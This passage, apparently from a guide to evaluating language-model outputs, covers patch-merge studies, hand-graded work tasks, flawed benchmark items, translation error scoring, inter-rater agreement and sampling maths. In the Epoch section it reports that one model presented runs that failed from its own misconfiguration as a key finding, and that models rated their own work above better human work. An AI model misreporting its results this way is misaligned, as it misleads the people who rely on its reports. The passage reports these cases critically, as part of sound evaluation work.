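With m = 0.37, s = 0.68 and f = 0, q is 0.54. If the maintainers accept one bad patch in ten (f = 0.1), q drops to 0.47. The baseline, s, is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so q could range from 0.69 down to 0.46 even if f were zero. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The gap remains substantial throughout that range, but the 24-point estimate is less precise than its standard error of 2.7 suggests.

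Other expert reviews could easily add the same control by mixing some accepted human work in with the model's outputs. Without it, METR would have reported a gap of 35 points, and readers could not have known how much of that gap came from overly strict reviewers.

The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were badly written by the project's standards, for instance too long. These reasons show differences between models with almost equal test scores. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the study's 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. Opus 4 passed on nine more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. The main change was that on many problems where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote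 a patch whose only fault was code quality. This is progress, since poor style is usually easier to fix than a bug, but neither the test score nor the merge rate measures it well.

METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also prevent many of the style faults. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, in which case the 68% is too high and the corrected gap is too large. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing over time, but the trend is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release. All five models are now more than a year old.

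METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier and smaller study, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood. But only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Even if a third of all passing patches were acceptable, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about one time in five.

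All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, three had faulty documentation, and one did not implement the task correctly. Maintainers in the later study were told to ignore missing tests, which probably explains some of the difference in results. METR also estimated how long a person would need to repair each patch. The four passing patches would take an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on average on the tasks. These are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects, but someone deciding whether to use the model would learn more from them than from a count of rejections.

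### Real tasks graded by hand

Many kinds of work have no tests to run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and marked the results as it would an employee's (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

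In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones, so meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean doing 65% of the work. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

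The faults the graders described show why an automatic check would struggle with such work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that tested for a clear finding supported by data could easily have passed this report. To see the mistake, a reader had to know that missing answers often come from a badly configured experiment. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart crammed with information, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

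Epoch tested newer models a month later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* reports that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In October, the graders had scored GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 equally, although GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the index, 169 to 166.

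None of the six models in the November test met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have solved the problem.

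The 17-point gap between the two leading models comes from only eleven tasks. Each task contributes about nine points to the average, so very different results on two or three could account for the whole gap. The grades also depend partly on one organisation's taste. Another employer might accept the crowded chart or care much more about speed.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This makes sense if the aim is to track what models still can't do, but it means that the average understates how much of Epoch's work models can do, and that a finding of "no task met the standard" is partly due to the selection.

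### Right answers marked wrong

Rereading low-scoring outputs can also uncover faults in the reference answers or the grader. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that becomes strong on a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. The reference descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database, and were also written by a language model, based on examples of the text. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each new description's similarity to the reference from 0 to 1.

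The team then reread 100 descriptions that had scored 0 and looked for the source of each failure:

| Source of the zero score | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong, vague or ambiguous reference description | 43.5% |
| Error by the model | 27% |
| Feature so rarely active that there were too few examples to describe it well | 18% |
| Judge's mistake over a slight difference in wording | 11% |

One feature, for instance, responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The model correctly described it as responding to comparisons and contrasts, but got a 0 because the reference description was that it responded to technical terms about computation.

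Li and colleagues emphasise that only about 27% of the zeros were genuine errors with no other explanation. But they also class the zeros for rarely active features as model errors, which raises the model's share to about 45%. Those descriptions are still wrong, even if the scarcity of examples helps explain why. The remaining zeros, more than half, came from the references or the judge. The team had some reason to be lenient because it was assessing its own models, but a separate test provides evidence that the references were poor. In that test, a model used each description to predict where the feature would be active, and descriptions from the best of the trained models gave significantly more accurate predictions than the references did.

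The audit covered only outputs that had scored 0, so it could find scores that were too low but not scores that were too high. A wrong description that matches a wrong reference will score 1. This could happen fairly often here, because the trained models had learned from references in the same database and may have picked up its typical mistakes. The paper suggests that automatic metrics may underestimate the models' true performance, but the team would also have to reread a sample of high-scoring outputs to establish that.

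Rereading only the failures or only the passes can bias the corrected score. Suppose an automatic grader passes 80 of 100 outputs. If an expert rereads the 20 failures and finds six acceptable, the score rises to 86. If the expert then rereads the 80 passes and rejects eight, it falls to 78. METR's 2026 study had the opposite bias because it concentrated on passes, but it used the 31 failed patches as a check. These covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of them. With so few problems, the true rate of wrong rejections could be as high as about 18%, which would shrink the corrected gap from 24 points to roughly 12.

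### Faulty benchmark items

OpenAI found many more faulty tests in the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and explained in February 2026 why it had stopped reporting scores on it. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and judged that 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. Some tests required a detail that was not in the description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected patches that worked. Others checked for features that were not in the description. The benchmark is called "Verified" because human developers had screened all 500 problems for such faults before its release.

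The two findings conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are bound to be more common. It also counted problems with faulty tests, while METR counted good patches that were rejected. These counts can differ because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for another reason. OpenAI's 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and its audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's problems.

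As models improve, faulty benchmark items make up a larger share of their failures. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items have wrong answers or impossible tests, and a good model fails all of them. Those items make up one-eighth of its failures if it scores 60%, but five-sixths if it scores 94%, at which point someone reading its errors would mostly learn about the benchmark. Near the top of the scale, a further gain may be a bad sign, because a model can pass an impossible item only by luck or by having seen the answer. OpenAI reported that the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem, for some SWE-bench tasks, which suggests that the models had been trained on those tasks.

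Benchmarks of expert knowledge have similar faults. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects. In July 2025 the AI-for-science lab FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The benchmark's own team later had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health and put the rate of disagreement at about 18%. Disagreement doesn't always mean the answer is wrong, since specialists can disagree about questions at the edge of their field. But a difference of a few points between two models on those questions is hard to interpret when so many reference answers are in doubt.

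Some organisations now audit benchmarks routinely. Epoch AI launched a series of benchmark reviews in October 2026, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart reported four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Epoch could not reach a verdict on four other benchmarks because too little information about them had been published. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, but the four without a verdict point to a practical obstacle, since outsiders can't reread unreleased items and outputs.

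An evaluator who finds a faulty item should correct or remove it for every model under comparison. Changing the label only where it hurt one model would give that model an advantage over the others. The evaluator should also look for faults among items the models got right, because if a team inspects only its own model's failures, every correction it makes will raise that model's score.

### Marking errors in translations

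Researchers in machine translation ran into these problems before chatbots existed, and some of them based the score on errors marked by experts. In their method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator reads the source and the translation side by side, marks each faulty passage, and gives it a category and a severity. The main categories include accuracy (such as mistranslations or omissions), fluency (such as grammar or spelling), terminology and style. An error is major if it could mislead or confuse the reader, and minor if the reader would notice it but still understand the text.

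Each error then receives a weight. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used these:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Output so bad that it is not a translation of the source | 25 |
| Other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

A segment's score is the sum of its error weights, and a system's score is the average across its segments, so lower is better. A segment is usually a sentence. Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take a tablet after meals. One translation reads smoothly but says "before meals", and scores 5 for a major accuracy error. Another gets the instruction right but has two awkward phrases and a missing full stop, and scores 2.1. A person who read only the translations might well prefer the first.

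Choosing the weights is the same kind of decision as choosing β in the Fβ score. One major error counts for less than six minor ones if its weight is 5, but for more if its weight is 10. Because MQM keeps the marked errors, anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the scores without anyone rereading the translations. An average of ratings from 0 to 100 can't be recalculated with different weights in this way.

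Freitag and colleagues applied the method to leading systems from the 2020 evaluation at WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose organisers compare systems on shared texts. They covered English to German and Chinese to English, and included human translations among the outputs. The organisers' original ranking, based on people's numerical ratings of the translations, placed some machine systems level with or above human translators. The professional translators ranked the outputs substantially differently and clearly preferred the human translations.

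The new evaluation added error marking, but it also used professional raters and showed them each sentence in the context of its whole document. To help separate the effects of these changes, Freitag and colleagues collected simple ratings, without error marking, from professionals and from crowd workers. The professionals' ratings agreed much better with the MQM results than the crowd workers' did, so expertise probably accounted for a large part of the reordering. Some automatic metrics even agreed better with MQM than the crowd workers did, so when a metric and an untrained rater disagree, the rater may be wrong.

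Full MQM annotation is slow and requires trained translators, which limits how many systems and languages an evaluation can cover. WMT therefore adopted a simpler method for its main human ranking in 2024, called error span annotation, which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed that year. MQM stayed in use for some language pairs, especially in tests of automatic metrics. In error span annotation, the annotator marks each faulty passage as a major or minor error, then gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. The annotator doesn't categorise the errors, so somebody has to go back and code the marked passages to find out what kinds of error a system makes.

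## How far do readers agree on why an output failed?

Error marks on a translation and codes on a model's mistakes both depend on who assigns them. One reader coded twenty of model B's forty errors as indirect requests. To check whether another reader would get the same count, the evaluator gives the codebook to a second person, who codes the same forty errors without seeing the first person's labels.

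### Cohen's kappa

Suppose the two coders produce these results:

| | Second coder: indirect request | Second coder: something else |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: indirect request | 15 | 5 |
| First coder: something else | 3 | 17 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 errors, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Some of that would happen by luck. The first coder used the label for 50% of the errors and the second for 45%. If both had assigned it at random at those rates, they would both have chosen it for 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the errors and both have rejected it for 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, which makes a chance agreement of 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining, non-chance agreement that the coders achieved:

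κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Whether 0.60 is good enough depends on which scale the evaluator uses. Landis and Koch, in a widely cited scale, call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", while UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) calls the same range "fair". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a related measure called alpha, sets 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value even for tentative conclusions. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) points out that Landis and Koch themselves described their bands as "clearly arbitrary". The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only forty errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.85.

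Kappa doesn't show whether either coder is right, because both can make the same mistake. Even perfect agreement that a message is an indirect request would not prove that the indirect wording made B miss it. Kappa also doesn't show what kinds of messages the coders disagree on, so the evaluator has to read the eight disputed messages to find out. If most of them are questions like "Is it normal to still be bringing up water after three days?", the codebook needs a clearer rule about questions.

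After adding the rule, the coders can't recode the same forty errors and report the higher kappa, because they have already discussed the answers. Virginia Tech's course page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* advises setting aside a fresh batch for the coders to label separately before any discussion.

Kappa also depends on how common a code is. Suppose each coder applies "emergency already over" to five of the forty errors, and three of those are the same. They disagree on only four errors, so observed agreement is 0.90. But if they each applied the code to five errors at random, they would still agree on about 78% of the forty, so kappa is only 0.54. That lower value is informative, since the coders agree on just three of the seven errors that either of them gave the code. Still, an evaluator shouldn't rank a rare code against a common one by kappa alone.

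### When one failure fits two categories

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) began as a comparison of how models fail at mathematics but became a test of the failure categories instead. Twelve models answered school-level word problems in eleven languages, produced by varying the numbers in eight templates, which gave 2,316 usable records. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked each answer against the reference and quoted any evidence it found of three kinds of failure. In "compositional collapse", the response identifies a required part of the problem but then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are correct but a later one introduces an error that carries through the rest. The third kind was a broken output format, and a remainder category covered everything else.

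A program then gave each failure a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. It checked collapse first, and collapse was the most common label for all twelve models. But 50.1% of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift. This overlap is likely because a model that forgets a condition halfway through a correct solution fits both definitions.

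When Beesetty checked drift first, drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across the six possible orders of checking the categories, collapse's share of all failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge, was the only model whose result didn't change. Only 10.9% of its failures had evidence for several categories. Its mistakes may have been more clear-cut, or it may have classified its own outputs differently.

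The share of failures with any evidence of collapse doesn't depend on the order, and ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across the models. It still relies on the judge recognising collapse correctly, so Beesetty compared the judge's labels with human labels.

### Agreement about the answer, disagreement about the cause

Native speakers, one for each of the eleven languages, read 179 of the transcripts. They recorded whether the final answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the model had shown collapse, meaning it had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They agreed with the judge on correctness 97.8% of the time (kappa 0.932). On the 142 answers they considered wrong, they agreed with the judge about collapse only 50.7% of the time, compared with 45.7% expected by chance (kappa 0.093). The judge found collapse in 94 of those answers and the readers in 52.

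A kappa that low could mean the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that the judge applied it unusually. To find out which, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers. The second-round readers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, they agreed with the first-round readers 83.5% of the time (kappa 0.659), while neither round's kappa with the judge exceeded 0.094.

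People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently, though leaving out the unclear cases makes agreement look higher. Counting them all as "no collapse" barely changes kappa, but counting them all as "collapse" lowers it to 0.467.

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions as the human readers. On the 106 answers that the model and both rounds of readers each gave a definite label, the model's kappa with the second-round readers rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Its kappa with its own earlier labels was only 0.197.

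The judge's original instructions differed from the readers' in four ways. They told the judge to count details the model had invented as well as details it had noticed, to look for evidence of every kind of failure, and to judge against the reference answer, and they gave no example. The experiment changed all four at once, so it can't show which one mattered. The readers and the re-instructed judge also saw the same example, so they may agree partly because it gave them all the same narrow view of the category.

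Checking the judge against another model would not have revealed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original instructions, had a kappa of 0.348 with Claude's labels but at most 0.090 with either round of readers.

### A clause missing from two translations

The judge found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first-round readers did. When Beesetty split the answers by problem, most of the excess came from one pair of problems, where the ratio was 4.18, compared with 1.17 for the other problems.

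Both problems ask what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The reference answer of 89% (801 of 900) counts Ibrahim's 702 puppies as spotted, while the translated text supports only 11% (99 of 900). All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages, often because they had correctly answered the translated question.

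In the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers that people reviewed, the judge recorded collapse 27 times, the first-round readers four times and the second-round readers eight times. One reader explained, without being asked, that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned." Automatically comparing the numbers in each translation could not catch this fault, because the number 13 was still present.

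The faulty translations explain much of the judge's excess, but not its low agreement with people on individual answers. Without those two problems, kappa rises only from 0.093 to 0.180.

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares models by how they fail:

1. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
2. If a program assigns labels in a fixed order, reverse the order and see whether the most common category changes.
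3. Have people label a sample independently, and include the hard cases. When readers for only six languages had replied, the judge and the readers found collapse at nearly the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%), because those were the languages in which the models did best.
4. If one rater uses a label much more often than another, find the items responsible before reporting the difference as a rate.

The study tested one category that Beesetty had defined, on one type of problem and with one main judge, so readers may agree more when they use other taxonomies. Poor agreement on individual answers doesn't prove that a comparison between models is wrong. In the invented example, the coders disagree about eight of B's errors but report similar totals of indirect requests, 20 and 18.

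### Simpler questions and broader categories

Readers seem to agree better when they answer a separate yes-or-no question about each feature of a text. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between pairs of models that each held half the information needed to solve a puzzle. Four experts labelled 100 of the conversations, recording whether every claim came from information the models had been given, whether either model asked the other for a specific fact, whether the models combined their information before deciding, and whether the model receiving an answer recalculated it.

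The experts' agreement on the four questions ranged from 0.40 to 0.69, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters. An LLM judge's kappa with the expert majority was 0.51 on recalculation and 0.67 to 0.73 on the other three questions. A conversation could have any combination of the four features, so the order of the tests could not affect the totals.

Readers also agree more on broad categories than on detailed ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), three annotators each labeled 200 failed debates between models, assigning every label that applied. Their agreement was 0.82 on broad categories and 0.73 on detailed ones, which developers usually need in order to know what to fix.

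These two figures divide the number of labels that annotators shared by the number that any of them used. Unlike kappa, they don't correct for chance agreement. The correction would matter here because one broad category, failure to recover from a mistake, appeared in 94.9% of failed debates, according to the study's automatic labels. Two people who each ticked that category at random that often would agree on about 90% of debates.

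### Should coders have to agree?

All these calculations are based on the assumption that two coders should reach the same result. Coding-reliability researchers hold this view, and *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) argues that measuring agreement can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate.

Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, call attempts to demonstrate coding reliability in reflexive analysis "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless", because such analysis relies on the researcher's own perspective. They add in *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis* (University of Auckland) that high agreement shows only that two people have learned to code alike, not that their coding is accurate. They also think codes simple enough for several people to apply the same way are often superficial.

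Beesetty's results support the point about learning to code alike, since the same model agreed or disagreed with people depending on its instructions. But an evaluator who is counting errors wants coders to code alike. By contrast, a theme such as "people hide their need so as not to be a burden" could persuade a clinic to reword its message form even if a second researcher had described the messages differently.

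McDonald and colleagues give similar guidance for human-computer interaction research. They see a strong case for measuring agreement when findings depend on counts. They also recommend it when several coders divide the material, when coders apply categories fixed in advance, and when other researchers may want to reuse the codebook. By this standard, the study of advice for abuse victims should have measured agreement on its error patterns.

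They consider agreement unnecessary or unsuitable when codes are only a step towards a theme or theory, when a single researcher draws on long fieldwork, when participants interpret their own data, or when coding takes almost no interpretation. In their own study, two of them judged whether papers were mainly qualitative and reported a kappa of 0.849 on 70 papers, but they didn't calculate kappa for noting whether a paper mentioned a particular statistic.

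They also warn that pressure to agree can erase a minority view. If a nurse and a receptionist code a patient's message differently, the nurse may have recognised a symptom, and a vote or compromise could lose that information.

Few qualitative papers in human-computer interaction report a measure of agreement. McDonald and colleagues examined 251 such papers published at two major conferences from 2016 to 2018. Only 32 reported a measure, although 139 described reaching agreement, often through discussion. Of the 27 papers that mentioned a codebook, ten reported a measure.

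The guidelines have not ended the dispute. In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) analysed 919 publications that cite the guidelines and found that interpretive aims still appear alongside expectations about agreement and validation. They criticise "pseudo-quantitative coding practices" and want researchers to show how they reached their interpretations.

### Repeating a whole evaluation

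Even a high kappa measures agreement only among the people in one study. Repeating the evaluation with new people is a stricter test. Researchers in language processing often treat human judgment as the final test of quality, but *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, by Belz, Thomson and colleagues, reports that these researchers almost never check whether a second run would support the same conclusions.

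Repeating old evaluations is often impractical. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a search for studies to repeat, only 13% of papers had low enough barriers to reproduction. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz) describes flaws in every experiment selected for a coordinated set of repeats. Some researchers had loaded the wrong outputs, excluded participants without a predefined rule, or reported incorrect numbers.

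Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, present repeats of six experiments. The table gives the results for five of them, as the number of pairs of systems that people ranked in the same order as before:

| What people judged | Systems | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries were | 4 | 6 of 6 |
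| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Whether definitions of scientific terms contained errors | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 2 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in another |

The sixth experiment compared how well paraphrasing systems preserved meaning, and Arvan and Parde, in *ReproHum*, confirmed its original ranking.

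Random rankings would keep about half the pairs in order, so keeping six out of fifteen is no evidence of replication. The system that ranked first for preserving meaning came last in the repeat. For readability, all three systems stayed in the same order, even though their ratings fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

The definitions experiment is the closest of the six to error analysis, because two evaluators decided whether each definition contained an error. In the original study, both evaluators found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between systems almost disappeared.

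Yet the evaluators within each study agreed reasonably well. Belz and colleagues also report the share of definitions in which at least one evaluator found an error, and the two sets of figures together imply that each pair of evaluators agreed on 73% to 81% of each system's definitions. Similarly, two coders on one team may agree about B's errors while another team reaches a different total.

Vague tasks and small samples probably explain some failed replications. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) repeated a study in which people rated the fluency of generated texts. It also collected ratings from a broader group, from the same people at different times, and under a different definition of fluency. The results suggested that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its task was ambiguous.

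Most of these repeats tested ratings or rankings, so they are only indirect evidence about coded reasons. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated an evaluation closer to error coding. Annotators judged a program that detects missing or added content in translations, and chose reasons for their verdicts from a list. The original covered translation from English into Chinese and German, but the repeat covered only German because of the availability of skilled annotators. Evaluators can make their work easier to repeat by releasing the outputs, the codebook and each coder's separate labels.

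## How many outputs have to be read, and at what cost?

One person can read model B's forty errors in an afternoon. If the clinic then uses B on 10,000 messages a month, nobody can read all the outputs, so the evaluator has to decide how many to sample based on the aim. Finding out what kinds of failure occur usually takes fewer outputs than estimating how common each kind is.

### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

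Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of outputs. The chance that one random output is free of it is 1 − p, and the chance that n random outputs are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The reader's chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of outputs with the failure | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 30 outputs | Chance of seeing it in 100 outputs |
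|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 79% | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3% | 10% |

The last two columns match current advice to developers. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend reviewing at least 100 transcripts, the first 30 without any help from a model. Thirty transcripts will reveal most of the common failures, but a failure that occurs in 1% of transcripts will be absent from a sample of 100 more than a third of the time.

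The share p refers to whatever pool the reader draws from. B makes forty errors per thousand messages, so a failure behind 5% of its errors affects only two messages in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of seeing that failure, a reader has to read 59 outputs if drawing from a large pool of errors, but 1,497 if drawing from all outputs. This is a good reason to begin with the errors when reference answers exist.

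Reading 59 outputs gives only about a 60% chance of seeing all of ten different failures that each occur in 5% of outputs. Raising that chance to 95% takes a little over 100 outputs. A reader who wants two examples of a failure before creating a code needs 93 outputs instead of 59, and a reader who recognises the failure only half the time needs 119.

### The five-user rule

Usability researchers have used the same formula since the early 1990s to decide how many people should test an interface. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted it to data from five interfaces tested with users and six reviewed by evaluators. If an interface has N problems and one session reveals the average problem with probability λ, then i sessions should reveal N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ) of them. The mean λ was 0.31, so five users should find 84% of the problems.

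Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, turned this into a famous rule. He argued that a team with money for fifteen users should run three tests of five users each and revise the interface after each one, because a redesign may not fix the old problems and may add new ones. He also recommended more users when an interface serves distinct groups, such as children and parents.

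In the original data, λ varied around its mean from 0.12 to 0.58, so five users would find anywhere from 47% to 99% of the problems. Usability researchers have also long objected to using one average for problems that differ in how easy they are to find. If half the problems each have a 55% chance of appearing in a session and the other half each have a 7% chance, the average is still 31%, but five users would find only 64% of the problems. Fifteen users would find 83%, while the formula predicts over 99%.

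Nielsen and Landauer's own data show signs of this. In their test of an office software package, 15 users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which appeared with only one user. On average, each user therefore revealed about five problems that nobody else did, but the fitted curve predicts about three new ones from the fifteenth user.

Language-model failures probably vary at least as much. The rule also depends on the team fixing the problems it finds and testing again. An evaluator choosing between two finished models has no second round of testing, so a small first sample is harder to defend.

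### Reading until nothing new appears

Qualitative researchers usually decide when to stop by looking for saturation, the point at which new material yields no new codes. Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea as part of grounded theory. Researchers often declare saturation without showing how they judged it. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes a way to calculate it.

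In the worked example, the first four interviews produce 37 themes. The researcher then counts the new themes in each overlapping pair of later interviews and divides by 37. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven themes (19%), interviews 6 and 7 add four (11%), and interviews 7 and 8 add one (3%). If the threshold is 5%, the researcher can stop after interview 8.

Guest and colleagues tried the method on 10,000 random resamples from each of three completed interview studies. In two of them, reading typically stopped under the 5% rule when about 80% of the study's codes had appeared. In the third, which had a more varied sample, the figure was 62% to 71%. Saturation by this measure can therefore leave a third of the codes undiscovered. Guest and colleagues accept that nobody can know what further interviews would have added, but cite evidence that the most common themes appear early.

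An evaluator reading short outputs needs to see more than two or three in a row with nothing new before stopping, because an output like B's yields one code or none, while an interview can yield a dozen. If 20 random outputs in a row show nothing new, undiscovered failures could still affect up to about 14% of outputs. A run of 59 lowers that limit to 5%. Both limits are slightly too low, because the reader stops when a run happens to show nothing new.

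The number of codes that have appeared only once is another sign of how close a reader is to saturation. If there are six such codes in 100 outputs, the next output has roughly a 6% chance of showing something new, according to an estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Readers reach saturation sooner when they merge codes, so a reader with three very broad codes may reach it after ten outputs without having learned much.

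### How common is each failure?

If 20 of 100 random outputs contain a failure, the best estimate of its frequency is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. Finding 80 cases in 400 outputs would give a narrower interval of 16% to 24%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as much reading.

These figures come from the Wilson interval. With k cases in n outputs, p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

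(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The more familiar textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works poorly on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. At 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If no output contains the failure, the interval shrinks to zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the failure never happens. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

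*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, gives a "rule of three" for counts of zero. If none of n patients has a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Finding no failures in 100 outputs therefore still allows a failure rate of about 3%. The rule follows from the detection formula, since a failure with a 3% rate has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 outputs.

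An evaluator who wants to predict future errors still faces this uncertainty after reading every error in a test set. Indirect requests account for 20 of B's 40 errors, but their long-run share could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

### Which outputs to read

A simple random sample needs no correction, but most of the outputs in it may be correct and dull.

A stratified sample divides the pool into groups and draws at random within each. Suppose B labels 1,000 of the month's 10,000 messages urgent and 9,000 routine, and a nurse reads 100 from each group. She finds 20 false alarms among the urgent labels and two misses among the routine ones. The raw error rate is 22 out of 200, or 11%, but the nurse read one in ten of the urgent labels and only one in ninety of the routine ones. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each group by its share of the pool:

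(0.1 × 20%) + (0.9 × 2%) = 3.8%.

Her sample contains ten times as many false alarms as misses, but the whole month would contain about 200 false alarms and 180 misses. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) describes the general method, which comes from survey research and weights each item according to its chance of selection. The estimate of 180 misses is very imprecise, with an interval from about 50 to 630, because it depends on two messages. An evaluator who cares most about misses should therefore have the nurse read more of the messages labeled routine.

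Evaluators can group outputs by an unreliable signal, such as a model's stated confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the estimate remains valid as long as outputs are selected at random within each group and the weights are right. A poor signal only makes the grouping less useful.

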